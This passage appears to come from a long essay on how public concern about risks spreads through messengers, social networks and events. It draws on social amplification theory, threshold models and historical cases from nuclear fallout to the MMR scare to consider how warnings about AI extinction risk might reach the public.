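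The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant is an example of amplification, in which public reaction increases the effects of a risk. The accident was unlikely to kill anyone, but it led to stricter regulation and more opposition to nuclear power. The opposite process, attenuation, kept the public from taking much interest in the dangers of indoor radon, smoking and driving without a seat belt.

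The framework implies several things about a public figure's warning:

- A large volume of coverage can raise concern even when the coverage is balanced, because reassurance may not cancel out fear.
- Disputes between experts tend to raise concern about a risk that people already fear, because the public concludes that nobody understands it.
- A prestigious source can make up for thin facts, at least in the short run.
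- The same claim is more convincing when several different sources repeat it.

Kasperson and colleagues also argue that people react to what an event seems to reveal about the future. A train crash that kills many people may cause little wider alarm, because people think they understand trains, while a small accident at a laboratory working with a new technology may cause a great deal. They list resignations "in conscience" among the events that can have this effect, because people infer that managers are hiding the danger. A researcher who resigns from an AI company could therefore alarm people who never hear his argument.

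Laboratory evidence supports part of this. *The Amplification of Risk in Experimental Diffusion Chains* (Moussaïd et al., 2015) describes an experiment in which one person received information about the benefits and harms of a controversial antibacterial agent and told a second person, who told a third, and so on through chains of ten people. Jagiello and Hills (2018) cite it as a direct test that found amplification. The messages became shorter and less accurate as they were passed along. People conveyed their judgement of the risk more reliably than the facts, because each person adjusted the message to fit what they already thought. If conversations about AI work the same way, Dana will hear little of the physicist's reasoning, but she'll get a fairly good idea of how worried the teacher is.

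Social amplification theory is weak on prediction. Kasperson and colleagues called it a "fledgling conceptual framework" and left open whether it would ever predict how the public responds to a new risk. It lists many influences but gives them no weights, so people can use it to explain either panic or indifference after the event. The idea of amplification is also ambiguous. A researcher writing for the James Hutton Institute asks whether the risk becomes "louder or riskier", meaning whether the coverage is out of proportion or the danger itself has grown. Judging coverage to be out of proportion requires a standard, which in practice has been the experts' estimate of the risk. AI risk has no such standard because the experts disagree so widely, so people who say the media have amplified the risk of extinction from AI are mostly saying which experts they believe.

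### Why belief spreads more slowly than news

Network researchers call news a simple contagion because people can learn it from a single contact. A teacher, for example, needs to tell someone only once that a physicist has warned about AI. Worry about the warning may be a complex contagion, which means that people usually need to encounter it in several others before they start to worry themselves.

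News and worry spread best through different kinds of networks. Suppose Dana has six friends who all know one another. If one of them hears some news, the other five soon hear it too, and most of them end up telling Dana something she already knows. The news would travel further if her friends lived in six different towns and each knew different people. But if Dana needs to see three friends worried before she worries, the tight group works better, because its members can convince one another and Dana then sees them all worried at once.

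Centola (2010), in *The Spread of Behavior in an Online Social Network Experiment*, tested how a network's structure affects the spread of a behavior. He recruited 1,528 people from health websites and gave each an anonymous profile and a fixed set of six or eight "health buddies", whom they could not contact directly. In each of six trials, he randomly assigned people to one of two networks of 98 to 144 members. In the clustered network, a person's buddies were also linked to one another. In the random network, people had the same number of buddies but without these overlapping links. Centola then invited one member's buddies to join a health forum open only to participants. Each time someone joined, their buddies were told by email.

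After three weeks, the behaviour had reached an average of 53.77% of people in the clustered networks and 38.26% in the random ones. It spread more than four times as fast in the clustered networks. People were significantly more likely to join after a second email than after one, and a third email raised the chance further, but by less. Additional emails had no significant effect, possibly because few people received that many. Social scientists had assumed for about 35 years that more links between distant groups make things spread faster, and Centola told MIT News that it was "startling to see that this is not always the case".

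Centola's participants only had to join a free forum, and nobody in the experiment had a reason to argue against joining. The belief that AI could kill everyone is more disturbing and faces opposition, so people may need more reinforcement to adopt it. But the experiment measured only behaviour, and people may adopt a belief more easily than a habit because they can keep a belief private. The experiment is good evidence that repetition by different contacts can matter, but it doesn't show how many contacts people need to hear from before they worry about AI.

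It also helps explain why a warning can reach a huge audience and change little. When a film star warns ten million people, each of them hears the warning once, and many may also need to hear it from someone they know. Hearing it again often adds little evidence that the warning is true, because that person may have seen the same interview. A group of friends can reinforce a mistake in the same way.

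### How one person can stop a cascade

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) defines a person's threshold as the number of others who must do something before she will, and shows that small differences in thresholds can greatly change the outcome. He mostly discussed riots, but also applied the idea to strikes, votes and rumours. It can also apply to saying openly that one is worried about AI.

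In a group of 100 people with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the person with threshold 0 speaks without waiting for anyone. The person with threshold 1 has now seen one person speak, and joins. Two people have now spoken, which is enough for the person with threshold 2. This continues until all 100 have spoken.

If the second person's threshold rises from 1 to 2 and everyone else's stays the same, the first person still speaks, but no one else will speak after hearing only one person, so the total stays at one. An observer would probably call the original group deeply worried and this one complacent, even though the only difference is a one-step change in one person's threshold.

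In general, if r(t) is the share of people who have joined by round t, and F(x) is the share of people whose threshold is x or less, then:

r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

The process stops at the first point where F(r) = r. In more realistic groups, too, small changes can move that point a long way. If thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25 people and a standard deviation of 12.2, the process stops at about six people, but if the standard deviation is 12.3, nearly everyone joins.

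Suppose the stalled group now sees a famous person speak out. If people count her as one more adopter, the total goes from one to two. Both people with threshold 2 then join, which makes four, followed by those with thresholds 3 and 4, and so on until all 100 have joined. If people count only their peers, the total stays at one and nobody else joins. For example, a bus driver who would speak up after two other drivers did may not be influenced by a billionaire speaking up.

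The famous person can still restart the cascade in the second case by directly persuading anyone in the group. If a person with threshold 50 finds her convincing and speaks up, two peers have now spoken, which is enough for the people with threshold 2. Persuading one listener could therefore bring in the other 98 people, but only because the group was one speaker short. If the next-lowest threshold after 0 were 5, she would have to persuade four people.

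In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) point out that Granovetter did not test the model empirically. They also question the assumption that people stick rigidly to their thresholds. In their version, a person is likely to join once enough others have, but sometimes joins early or holds back. With the smaller of the two amounts of randomness they mainly use, someone with a threshold of 2 who sees one speaker has about a 45% chance of joining in any round, so the stalled group would probably not stay stalled for long. In their simulations, this randomness removed most of the fragility that Granovetter had found.

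Real groups also differ from the example because people don't see everyone. Dana sees her colleagues, her sister and people at her church, so a hundred worried people in the next town don't count toward her threshold. A famous person is unusual because nearly every group can hear them at once. Their warning may therefore matter most by prompting someone to speak first in many separate places.

### What conversation does when researchers measure it

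Banerjee, Chandrasekhar, Duflo and Jackson (2019), in *Using Gossips to Spread Information*, found that villagers can often identify who would be good at spreading information. In 521 villages in the Indian state of Haryana, they asked a few people to pass on information about monthly immunisation camps. They picked these people at random in some villages, and in others they picked people whom villagers had nominated as good at spreading information. About 22% more children were vaccinated each month in the villages with nominated spreaders than in those with randomly picked ones. People nominated as trustworthy did not do clearly better than people picked at random.

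That last result suggests that trust isn't the only thing that matters in a messenger. But parents who already want the vaccine only need to hear when and where the vaccination camp is, and someone good at gossip is well suited to spreading that information. People need more persuasion to believe a claim as strange as extinction by AI, so trust may matter more there.

Two studies of climate change come closer to showing persuasion. *Discussing Global Warming Leads to Greater Acceptance of Climate Science* (Goldberg, van der Linden and colleagues, 2019) surveyed the same Americans twice. People who discussed global warming more with friends and family in the first survey were more likely to know in the second that scientists agree about it. People who knew this also tended to believe more in human-caused warming, worry more about it and discuss it more later, so talk and belief seem to reinforce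 each other. The study did not assign anyone to have conversations, and people who talk about the climate may differ from others in ways the survey missed. AI experts also lack a similar consensus for conversations to pass on.

Lawson, Stevenson and colleagues (2019) tested the effect of conversation more directly in *Children Can Foster Climate Change Concern Among Their Parents*. They studied 238 pupils aged about 10 to 14 and 292 parents in coastal North Carolina. Some pupils took a course on climate change that included interviewing their parents about changes in the local weather. Concern rose more among these pupils' parents than among the other parents. The effects were largest among conservative parents and fathers, and daughters had more influence than sons.

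Parents may listen to a twelve-year-old with no credentials in climate science because they know that she has no political motive, or simply because they care what she thinks. Zaller's model predicts that conservative parents in particular would resist a warning from a politician or an environmental group, so the result suggests that family conversation can overcome an elite cue. The families lived where rising seas are a local problem, and the course gave them something visible to discuss. A lesson on runaway AI would give families far fewer visible examples.

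### Worries that people keep to themselves

Sometimes people are already worried and don't need persuading. Suppose six of the ten drivers at a depot worry about AI, and each would say so if they thought at least two others felt the same. None of them has ever mentioned it, so each assumes the others aren't worried and stays quiet too. Psychologists use the term "pluralistic ignorance" for situations like this, where most people in a group privately hold a view but believe that few others do.

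People can be far wrong about how many others share a view. *Americans Experience a False Social Reality* (Sparkman, Geiger and Weber, 2022) found that 66% to 80% of Americans supported various major climate policies, while the average American estimated between 37% and 43%. The finding that 53% of Americans think AI is likely to destroy humanity doesn't show whether they make a similar mistake about AI, because a pollster would have to ask separately how many people they think agree with them.

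Correcting people's mistaken beliefs about what others think can change what they do. Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, studied young married men in Saudi Arabia, where husbands usually had the final say on whether their wives took a job. Most of the men privately supported women working outside the home but underestimated how many other men did. The researchers told a randomly chosen half of them the true level of support in their group. About 32% of those men signed their wives up for a job-matching service, compared with about 23% of the men who weren't told.

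A prominent statement could do something similar for a worry about AI. It gives the drivers at Dana's depot a reason to raise the subject without admitting that they are worried, since one can ask the others what they thought of the interview. Each driver also knows that the others probably saw it. Chwe (2001) argues in *Rational Ritual* that public events owe much of their power to this kind of shared knowledge, because people often want to act only if others will. Sending each driver a letter with the same words would not have the same effect, because none of them would know that the others had received one.

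However, Dana learns only the physicist's opinion from the statement. She learns what the other drivers think from how they react to it. If two of them say they have been worried for months, all six may speak up. If the first to respond makes a joke of it and the rest laugh, each worried driver will be surer that she is alone in worrying. A joke is more likely if the speaker is disliked, because a driver who agreed with the warning would also seem to be siding with the speaker. A poll that found most drivers worried would correct the mistake more reliably than any speaker could, provided the drivers heard about it and believed it.

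## Did earlier risks reach the public through trusted figures?

Since 1945, people in many countries have come to fear dangers that few of them could check for themselves, such as those from nuclear fallout, cigarettes, pesticides and global warming. Scientists warned about each danger before most people had heard of it. Public opinion sometimes changed when they spoke, most clearly over smoking, as we would expect if credible messengers decide what the public believes. But on climate change, one scientist gave the US Senate much the same warning three times, and most Americans heard about it only after the third, which he gave during a drought.

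### Nuclear weapons

The public learned that atomic bombs were dangerous from the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, not from physicists. Some of the physicists who had worked on the bomb then warned that other countries would soon build it too, and that only international control could prevent a nuclear war. They founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, and Albert Einstein lent his name to their fundraising. In 1946 they helped persuade Congress to put atomic energy under a civilian commission. They had less influence on public opinion, and they did not win international control. Polls from the time suggest that most Americans still wanted to keep the bomb's secrets.

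Fallout was less familiar. On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, and it exploded with about two and a half times the force its designers expected. Radioactive ash fell on the *Lucky Dragon*, a Japanese tuna boat. All 23 crew members fell ill, and one died that September. Inspectors found radioactive tuna in Japanese fish markets. Women in a Tokyo suburb started collecting signatures against hydrogen bombs, and by August 1955 the campaign had more than 30 million, equal to about a third of Japan's population. Most of the people who carried the petition door to door were not known outside their neighbourhoods.

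In July 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell presented the Russell–Einstein Manifesto in London. Einstein had signed it shortly before he died. Its eleven signatories, ten of whom had won or would later win a Nobel Prize, warned that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race. Their warning drew partly on an accident that had already happened, citing the *Lucky Dragon*'s crew as evidence of how far fallout could travel. The manifesto's clearest effect was on other scientists, who began meeting across the Cold War divide in 1957 at what became the Pugwash conferences.

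Its effect on the public is hard to isolate. In early 1955 fewer than one in five Americans could tell Gallup what fallout was, and by 1957 about half thought it was a real danger, though the two polls asked different questions. Between the polls, governments also kept testing bombs, and the US National Academy of Sciences concluded that even small doses of radiation could damage genes. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere in 1963, nine years after the *Lucky Dragon* incident and ten months after the Cuban missile crisis.

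In 1983 the astronomer Carl Sagan, whom millions knew from television, warned that nuclear war could cause a "nuclear winter". He and his colleagues had calculated that soot from burning cities could block enough sunlight to cause years of cold and dark. According to the American Institute of Physics' *The Public and Climate Change Since 1980* (2025), they announced this at a carefully planned press conference, hoping to strengthen the movement against nuclear weapons, and Sagan's fame attracted the television cameras. But that movement was already huge. About a million people had marched for disarmament in New York more than a year earlier. From the start, people's views on disarmament usually predicted what they thought of the calculations.

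Sagan therefore seems to have given a worried public another reason to worry, with little sign that he persuaded people who weren't already worried. In 1991 he predicted that smoke from burning oil wells in Kuwait could cool South Asia enough to threaten its harvests. The wells burned for months, but the harvests survived. Laypeople could rarely check his forecasts, and this outcome gave them a reason to doubt him.

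### Smoking

Cigarettes are a better test of what messengers can do on their own, because no single disaster drew attention to them. Researchers in Britain and the United States published large studies linking smoking to lung cancer in 1950. Most Americans soon heard about the link, but fewer believed it. In polls collected in *North American Public Opinion on Health and Smoking* (Duch, Tedin and Williams, 2018), 82% of Americans in January 1954 had heard or read that smoking might cause lung cancer, and 39% believed that it was one of the causes. In 1957, 77% had heard of a new American Cancer Society report on smoking, a share George Gallup called "a phenomenal figure in polling annals", but only about half accepted that smoking caused lung cancer.

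By then, cigarette companies had found their own messengers, scientists whom smokers could agree with if they wanted to keep smoking. According to the Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society's *Blowing Smoke*, the six largest American manufacturers set up a research committee in 1954 that offered well-paid work to scientists who would cast doubt on the evidence.

On 11 January 1964 Luther Terry, the US Surgeon General, released the conclusions of an advisory committee of ten experts. He had excluded anyone who had already taken a public position on smoking, and he had let the tobacco industry object to nominees. About half of the members smoked. The committee did no experiments. *History of the Surgeon General's Report on Smoking and Health* recounts that it reviewed more than 7,000 existing articles and concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men. The evidence was mostly old, but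 a committee the industry had helped to vet had now accepted it.

In Gallup polls, the share of people who believed smoking causes lung cancer rose from 53% in July 1963 to 62% in March 1964, two months after the Surgeon General's report. The previous 14-point rise had taken more than nine years, and the next 5 points took another five. Gallup's figures also changed without a major report, from 55% in June 1959 to 47% in June 1962, so part of the nine-point rise may be noise or the continuation of an earlier rise. It is still the best evidence in any of these cases that an authority changed what the public believed.

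Some accounts make the change look larger. The National Library of Medicine's *The 1964 Report on Smoking and Health* compares 44% of Americans who believed smoking caused cancer in 1958 with 78% in 1968. But in the polls Duch and colleagues collected, Gallup's figure was still only 67% in July 1969. The 78% may come from a differently worded question. A comparison that starts in 1958 also includes any change in the five years before the report, which the report could not have caused.

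Behaviour changed much more slowly. The share of adults who told Gallup they smoked stayed between 40% and 45% from 1944 to 1972. Federal estimates show that Americans smoked about 4,345 cigarettes per adult in 1963 and about 3.5% fewer in 1964, but consumption had recovered more than half of that loss by 1966. The lasting decline came in the 1970s, after Congress had required warning labels and banned cigarette advertising on television and radio. Nicotine is addictive, so many smokers who believed the committee could not easily quit.

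### Pesticides

In the 1940s and 1950s, biologists reported that DDT and similar insecticides were killing birds and fish. Rachel Carson brought their findings to the public in *Silent Spring*, which *The New Yorker* began to serialise in June 1962. She was a marine biologist who had already written a bestseller about the sea, and she had no employer to protect. Few messengers on any of these risks had, as she did, an expert's knowledge, a large audience and no obvious motive to exaggerate.

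Carson's timing was also good. In July 1962, Americans learned that thalidomide, a sedative, had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children abroad. This showed readers that a chemical thought to be safe could do terrible harm, and Carson herself compared thalidomide to pesticides. Chemical companies attacked her book, but in May 1963, eleven months after the first instalment, President Kennedy's science advisers largely supported her.

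No series of polls tracked opinion on pesticides as Gallup's did on smoking, so nobody can say how many minds Carson changed. DDT sales, which are sometimes used as a substitute, are weak evidence of her influence. American farmers and officials cut their use of DDT from almost 80 million pounds in 1959 to less than 12 million a year by the early 1970s, but the decline began three years before *Silent Spring*, partly because insects were becoming resistant and farmers had newer chemicals to switch to. Carson's influence is easier to see in politics. Environmental groups formed to fight DDT in court, and in 1972, ten years after her book, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) banned most uses of DDT.

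### The ozone layer

In June 1974 two chemists, Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina, argued in *Nature* that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) would drift to the stratosphere and destroy the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light. Most aerosol sprays used CFCs as propellants. Neither man was famous, and nobody could see any damage. Scientists did not discover the ozone hole over Antarctica until 1985.

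Others quickly repeated the claim. In November 1974 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, petitioned for a ban on spray cans, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Freon Endangers Ozone Layer, Increases Risk of Skin Cancer, NRDC Charges* (1975). A husband in the popular television comedy *All in the Family* picked up his wife's hair spray and called it a killer. In June 1975 Johnson Wax, the country's fifth-largest aerosol maker, promised to stop using CFCs, and Oregon became the first state to ban them in sprays, according to NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest*. The company, now SC Johnson, says an industry executive urged it to wait for a longer study before acting on "emotion".

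The National Academy of Sciences confirmed the theory in September 1976 but advised the government to wait before regulating. A month later, federal agencies proposed a phase-out anyway. According to the EPA's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15* (1978), fluorocarbon releases from aerosols fell 41% before any federal ban took effect, from 511 million pounds in 1973 to about 300 million in 1977.

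Consumers' fear of skin cancer probably explains only part of the drop. Some manufacturers were already switching to other propellants before 1974, and by 1977 all of them knew that a ban was coming. The warning was also easy to act on, because shoppers could switch from spray to roll-on deodorant and lose almost nothing. Hair spray is easier to give up than nicotine, which may be the main reason two little-known chemists changed what people bought faster than the Surgeon General changed how much they smoked.

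The same evidence had less effect elsewhere. Resources for the Future, an American environmental research institute, noted at the time that most European countries and Japan were more cautious about regulating CFCs. Governments did not agree on a treaty to limit CFCs until 1987, thirteen years after the paper in *Nature* and two years after the discovery of the ozone hole. By then, television viewers had seen coloured maps of the hole.

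### Climate change

James Hansen, a climate scientist at NASA, sent an article on global warming to a *New York Times* reporter in 1981, and the greenhouse effect made the newspaper's front page for the first time. Other scientists gave interviews and testified to Congress. Almost none of this reached people who didn't follow science. Craig Trumbo found that 38% of Americans had heard of the greenhouse effect in 1981 and 40% in 1987, according to Dunwoody's *Setting The Agenda On Global Warming*.

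Worry rose more than awareness did. In polls cited by the National Academies, interviewers explained the greenhouse effect to respondents, and the share who then expressed a great deal of concern doubled from 12% in 1982 to 24% in 1986. Few people, however, would have thought of the subject if a pollster had not raised it.

NASA climate scientist James Hansen testified to Senate committees in June 1986, November 1987 and June 1988. Newspapers were busy covering a winter storm at the time of the second hearing, and Hansen afterwards told Senator Timothy Wirth's staff that hot weather might have helped. Wirth's committee held the next hearing in summer, on 23 June 1988, when much of the country was in drought and Washington reached a record temperature for the date. Hansen told the committee he was 99% confident that a long-term warming trend was under way. *Newsweek* put the greenhouse effect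 on its cover 18 days later, according to the Los Angeles Times (1988). American newspapers printed ten times as many articles on global warming in 1988 as in 1987. By September 1988, 58% of Americans had heard of the greenhouse effect, and 79% had by the following year.

Many people absorbed a stronger claim than Hansen made. The Associated Press report of the hearing (republished 2018) begins with his statement that the greenhouse effect could not be blamed for the drought at the time. He said only that warming would make such droughts more frequent. Some reporters wrote that he was virtually certain of a link to the drought, and others asked about a link so often that many people came to half believe in it. Some respected scientists publicly rebuked him for going too far. Few laypeople could have known how much of the story came from him.

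Researchers disagree about why 1988 was different. *The Rise and (Relative) Decline of Global Warming as a Social Problem* (Ungar, 1992) argues that scientists' claims attracted little attention until the drought created a "social scare". *Accommodating Climate Change Science* (Besel, 2013) argues that Hansen had also learned to speak to people who weren't scientists, which helps explain why his third testimony succeeded when the first two had not. The weather and his way of speaking changed together, so comparing the three hearings can't show how much each mattered. The comparison does suggest that his expertise was not enough on its own, because he had about as much in 1987.

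Several droughts in the early 1970s were not enough either. Many people began to suspect that humans were damaging the climate, but experts were still debating whether pollution would cause warming or a new ice age, as the American Institute of Physics recounts. The public therefore had no clear claim to focus its fears on. In 1988, a scientist's confident warning coincided with a frightening summer for the first time.

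Hansen and the drought made most Americans aware of global warming and worried many of them for a while, but it never became a top priority. During the period that Trumbo studied, usually only 5–9% of Americans called it the most important environmental problem, with a peak of 12% in November 1989. Extreme concern had declined by 1993, more than a decade before Al Gore's film made him the best-known advocate on an issue that increasingly divided the parties.

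### A false alarm about the MMR vaccine

Credible messengers can also be wrong. In February 1998 Andrew Wakefield, a doctor at a London teaching hospital, published a paper with colleagues in *The Lancet*, a leading medical journal. It described twelve children with bowel problems and developmental disorders, mostly autism. In eight cases, parents or a doctor had linked the start of the symptoms to the vaccine for measles, mumps and rubella (MMR). The paper did not claim to prove a connection, but at a press conference Wakefield recommended giving the three vaccines separately.

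No outbreak or accident accompanied his warning, but signs of autism, which parents could see for themselves, often become noticeable at about the age when children receive the vaccine. In England, the share of children vaccinated by their second birthday fell from about 91% in 1997–98 to 80% in 2003–04. Confirmed measles cases in England and Wales rose from 56 in 1998 to 1,370 in 2008.

Uptake dropped by about three percentage points in the first three years after the paper and by more than seven in the next three. News coverage surged in the winter of 2001–02, when the prime minister, Tony Blair, would not say whether his baby son had received the vaccine. Reporters often gave both sides equal space. *Towards a Better Map* (Hargreaves, Lewis and Speers, 2003) found that about half of the British public thought the evidence was equally balanced, although nearly all of it supported the vaccine's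 safety.

Smith, Ellenberg, Bell and Rubin (2008) reported in *Pediatrics* that in the United States, by contrast, the share of children who received their other vaccines but not MMR rose from about 0.8% to only 2.1%, and fell back before sustained media coverage began. Because the rise came before that coverage, worried doctors or well-read parents may have caused it. But the difference between the two countries suggests that a paper in a famous journal frightens few people unless journalists keep covering it.

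Goldman's advice to novices would have helped some parents. Wakefield had good credentials and published in an excellent journal, so anyone who judged him by those would have been misled. His financial interests were hidden until 2004, when the journalist Brian Deer revealed that Wakefield had received money through a lawyer who was preparing to sue the vaccine's makers. But most other specialists disagreed with him, and teams in several countries had independently looked for a link and found none. A parent who counted independent experts would have had the right answer years before the scandal. Uptake began to recover after 2004 and passed 91% again in 2011–12, about fourteen years after the paper.

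### What the cases have in common

| Risk | Who supplied the claim | Who certified it | Who widened the audience | Visible event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fallout | Physicists and doctors | National Academy of Sciences, 1956 | Einstein and Russell | *Lucky Dragon*, 1954 |
| Smoking | Medical researchers | Surgeon General's committee, 1964 | News media | None |
| Pesticides | Biologists | President's science advisers, 1963 | Carson | Thalidomide, 1962 (indirectly) |
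| Ozone | Rowland and Molina | National Academy of Sciences, 1976 | Campaigners and television | None until 1985 |
| Climate | Climate scientists | National Academy of Sciences, 1983, as real but tolerable | Hansen and Congress | Drought, 1988 |
| MMR | Wakefield | *The Lancet*, 1998 (retracted 2010) | Newspapers and television | None |

Scientists made the claim in every case, and a respected institution confirmed at least part of it. Famous people mattered less than one might expect, though Rachel Carson, who warned about pesticides, is the main exception. Einstein and Russell joined a debate over nuclear testing that began after fallout from a US test contaminated a Japanese fishing boat, and the campaigns against cigarettes and CFCs succeeded without anyone of comparable fame.

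Three of the six warnings spread without a visible disaster, and all three concerned personal choices about cigarettes, hair spray or childhood vaccination. People could not avoid fallout or climate change through their own choices, and both became widespread worries only after an event. Six cases are too few to establish a rule. If the pattern does hold, AI existential risk probably belongs with fallout and climate change, since refusing to use a chatbot does not protect anyone from a system someone else builds.

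Trusted figures are also more effective at raising an alarm than at countering one. IPS Journal reports that the share of Americans who thought genetically modified food was safe fell to 37% by 2014 and 27% by 2020, although about 88% of scientists in one survey considered it safe. Part of that fall may reflect changes in how pollsters asked the question. But only a minority thought the food was safe in either year, which suggests that people don't simply believe whatever most scientists vouch for.

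### Do events and news coverage explain more?

A rival view is that public concern depends mostly on events and the volume of news coverage, and that messengers mainly provide journalists with quotations. The sociologist Allan Mazur studied American coverage of climate change, ozone depletion, rainforest destruction and species extinction. Experts had known about all four for years before they suddenly became major news between 1987 and 1990. Coverage then fell and did not recover much between 1992 and 1996, even though the problems grew worse and the White House seemed sympathetic. Scientists kept warning about the problems in those years, with better evidence, so their credibility can't explain why the public heard less about these issues.

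Downs (1972) had already described a similar pattern, which he called the issue-attention cycle. A problem exists for years while only experts and interest groups worry about it. A dramatic series of events then alarms the public, which is at first enthusiastic about solving the problem. Once people realise how much a solution would cost, their interest gradually declines. In the last stage, the problem gets little attention except for occasional revivals. American interest in global warming between 1987 and 1993 fits this description fairly well.

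Other evidence suggests that policy activity and public beliefs can persist after attention to an issue declines. Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, counted 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 on which the US government created, replaced or abolished an organisation. In five policy areas where this activity peaked in the 1940s or 1960s, it was on average 66% higher after the peak than before. In polls from the decade after Downs wrote, pollution largely disappeared from Americans' lists of the biggest problems, but support for protecting the environment lasted, according to Resources for the Future. Belief that smoking causes lung cancer also kept rising, from 62% in 1964 to 81% in 1977, long after the Surgeon General's report had stopped being news. Events and news coverage seem to explain how prominent an issue is in people's minds better than they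 explain what people believe about it.

More coverage also doesn't guarantee many more readers. American newspapers wrote far more about global warming in late 1997 than they had that summer, but Resources for the Future found that the share of Americans who had read at least one story about it rose only from 28% in the summer to 32% by the winter. Television reached about half of the public. Heavy coverage may raise concern, as Kasperson and colleagues argue, but it can do so only among people who notice it.

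The strongest reason to include messengers is that most events need someone to explain them. A farmer can see his corn dying but not the greenhouse effect. The *Lucky Dragon*'s crew knew they were ill, but doctors and physicists had to work out why. Without a believable explanation, people may blame the wrong thing. Canadians surveyed in the early 1980s were about equally likely to blame climate change on industrial pollution, nuclear tests or space exploration. People seem to listen when an event prompts them to, and the messenger then influences what they conclude.

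### Warnings that people have forgotten

All six cases are famous, which makes them a poor sample, because people remember warnings that changed something and forget most of the others. Suppose credible scientists issue 180 warnings and cranks issue 20, and the public takes up a tenth of each group's warnings. Credibility makes no difference here, yet credible scientists gave 18 of the 20 successful warnings. A historian who studied only those 20 could easily conclude that credibility made warnings succeed, and would have to count the failures to discover that it didn't.

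Public warnings can fail even when they come from experts and follow widely reported deaths. In 1925 the physician Alice Hamilton and the physiologist Yandell Henderson, both respected experts on industrial poisons, warned publicly against adding lead to petrol. Five workers had recently died of lead poisoning at a New Jersey refinery, and newspapers had covered the deaths heavily. Oil companies still sold leaded petrol to American drivers for decades. One difference from smoking is that a government committee investigated leaded petrol and found no good reason for a ban.

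Other warnings failed because they were wrong. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. He became a television celebrity and his book sold millions of copies, but famine on that scale never came. Someone who studied only correct warnings would leave him out and conclude that scientists who alarm the public are usually right. The European Environment Agency's *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* (2001) helps explain why governments ignored good evidence about more than a dozen hazards, but it can't show how often early warnings are correct because it covers only hazards that proved real.

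Comparisons within a case are less vulnerable to this problem because the risk stays the same while something else changes. Examples include belief about smoking before and after January 1964, Hansen's testimony in 1987 and in 1988, and the fate of Wakefield's claim in Britain and in America. These comparisons support a real but limited role for messengers. However, all of these risks became famous, and more than one thing changed in each comparison. A better test would follow every warning that scientists published in some past year, such as 1960, to see which ones the public took up. Without such a test, historical cases can show that credible figures sometimes helped to spread a warning, but not how often they failed.

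## How much difference does the messenger make when it is measured?

To measure a messenger's effect, researchers would ideally give similar audiences the same words attributed to different sources, as Hovland and Weiss did with their Yale students, and then track what people did for months afterwards. Few have managed this outside the laboratory. Most studies compare people who heard a famous person's message with people who heard nothing or something quite different, so their results mix the effect of the speaker with the effect of the words. They are still better evidence than the history of smoking or climate change, because they quantify particular outcomes.

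### Famous patients

Celebrities who reveal an illness create natural experiments, because they don't time their announcements around other news or research. On 7 November 1991, the basketball star Magic Johnson announced that he had HIV, the virus that causes AIDS. Interviewers were already surveying men about AIDS at bus and train stops in downtown Chicago. They questioned 252 men before the announcement and 109 after it. The later group was more concerned about AIDS, wanted more information and talked about it more with friends.

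Philip Pollock, a political scientist, also happened to have a poll under way in Florida. According to the University of Central Florida's *Magic Johnson and Public Opinion on AIDS and Sex* (2011), he found that the announcement changed the basis of people's opinions about AIDS, at a time when much of the public still saw it as a "gay disease". Across the studies of the announcement, adults felt more vulnerable to HIV afterwards, while children and adolescents saw less risk.

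Cardazzi, Martin and Rodriguez (2023), in *Information shocks and celebrity exposure*, examined medical records instead of opinions. They found a large but temporary rise in AIDS diagnoses among heterosexual men, concentrated in areas that had seen more of Johnson before his announcement. AIDS usually develops years after infection, so most of these men must have caught the virus long before the announcement. The geographical pattern suggests that Johnson himself mattered, since a general surge of news about AIDS would have reached the other areas too. It is less clear why the rise ended, because diagnoses would fall once doctors had found the men who were already ill, even if people stayed just as worried.

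The actor Charlie Sheen disclosed in 2015 that he was HIV-positive. People made millions of online searches about HIV prevention and testing, and sales of the only rapid home HIV test in the United States reached a record, according to Infection Control Today's *Study Finds Charlie Sheen's HIV-Positive Disclosure Corresponded with Record Levels of HIV Testing*. Neither Sheen nor public health leaders had asked people to search for information or buy the test. People worked out for themselves what the news meant, and the test was already on sale.

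The actress Angelina Jolie wrote in the *New York Times* on 14 May 2013 that she had a harmful variant of the BRCA1 gene, which greatly raises the risk of breast and ovarian cancer, and that surgeons had removed both her breasts to prevent cancer. Desai and Jena (*BMJ*, 2016) used insurance records to count BRCA tests among American women before and after the article. The daily rate rose about 60%, from 0.71 tests per 100,000 women in the 15 business days before the article to 1.13 in the 15 business days after it. The rate had barely changed over the same weeks of 2012.

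Mastectomies did not rise with the tests. Average monthly tests rose from 16 per 100,000 women in January–April to 21 in May–December, but the share of tested women who had a mastectomy within 60 days fell from 10% to 7%. That is about 1.6 operations per 100,000 women a month before the article and 1.5 after, so almost none of the extra tests led to surgery.

Desai and Jena's explanation for why genetic testing rose but operations did not is that the women who came forward because of Jolie were less likely to carry the gene. A woman who tests negative has no reason to have the operation. Women who do have a reason are a better test of Jolie's influence, and *Longer term effects of the Angelina Jolie effect* (Evans, Wisely and colleagues, 2015) reported that preventive mastectomies increased among gene carriers and other high-risk women in Manchester. A well-known person may therefore be able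 to influence even a very serious decision, but only for the few people whose situation resembles hers.

*The Angelina Effect* (Borzekowski and colleagues, 2014) surveyed more than 2,500 American adults after Jolie's article and found that about three in four knew her story, but fewer than one in ten could correctly say how her cancer risk compared with that of a woman without the gene variant.

Johnson, Sheen and Jolie each spoke about their own medical condition, so they were evidence as well as messengers. Johnson in particular was proof that a rich, fit, heterosexual man could have HIV. Nobody can offer the same kind of proof about human extinction. Studies of famous patients also can't separate the effect of trust in the speaker from the effect of the shock of the news.

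### Trials that assign the message at random

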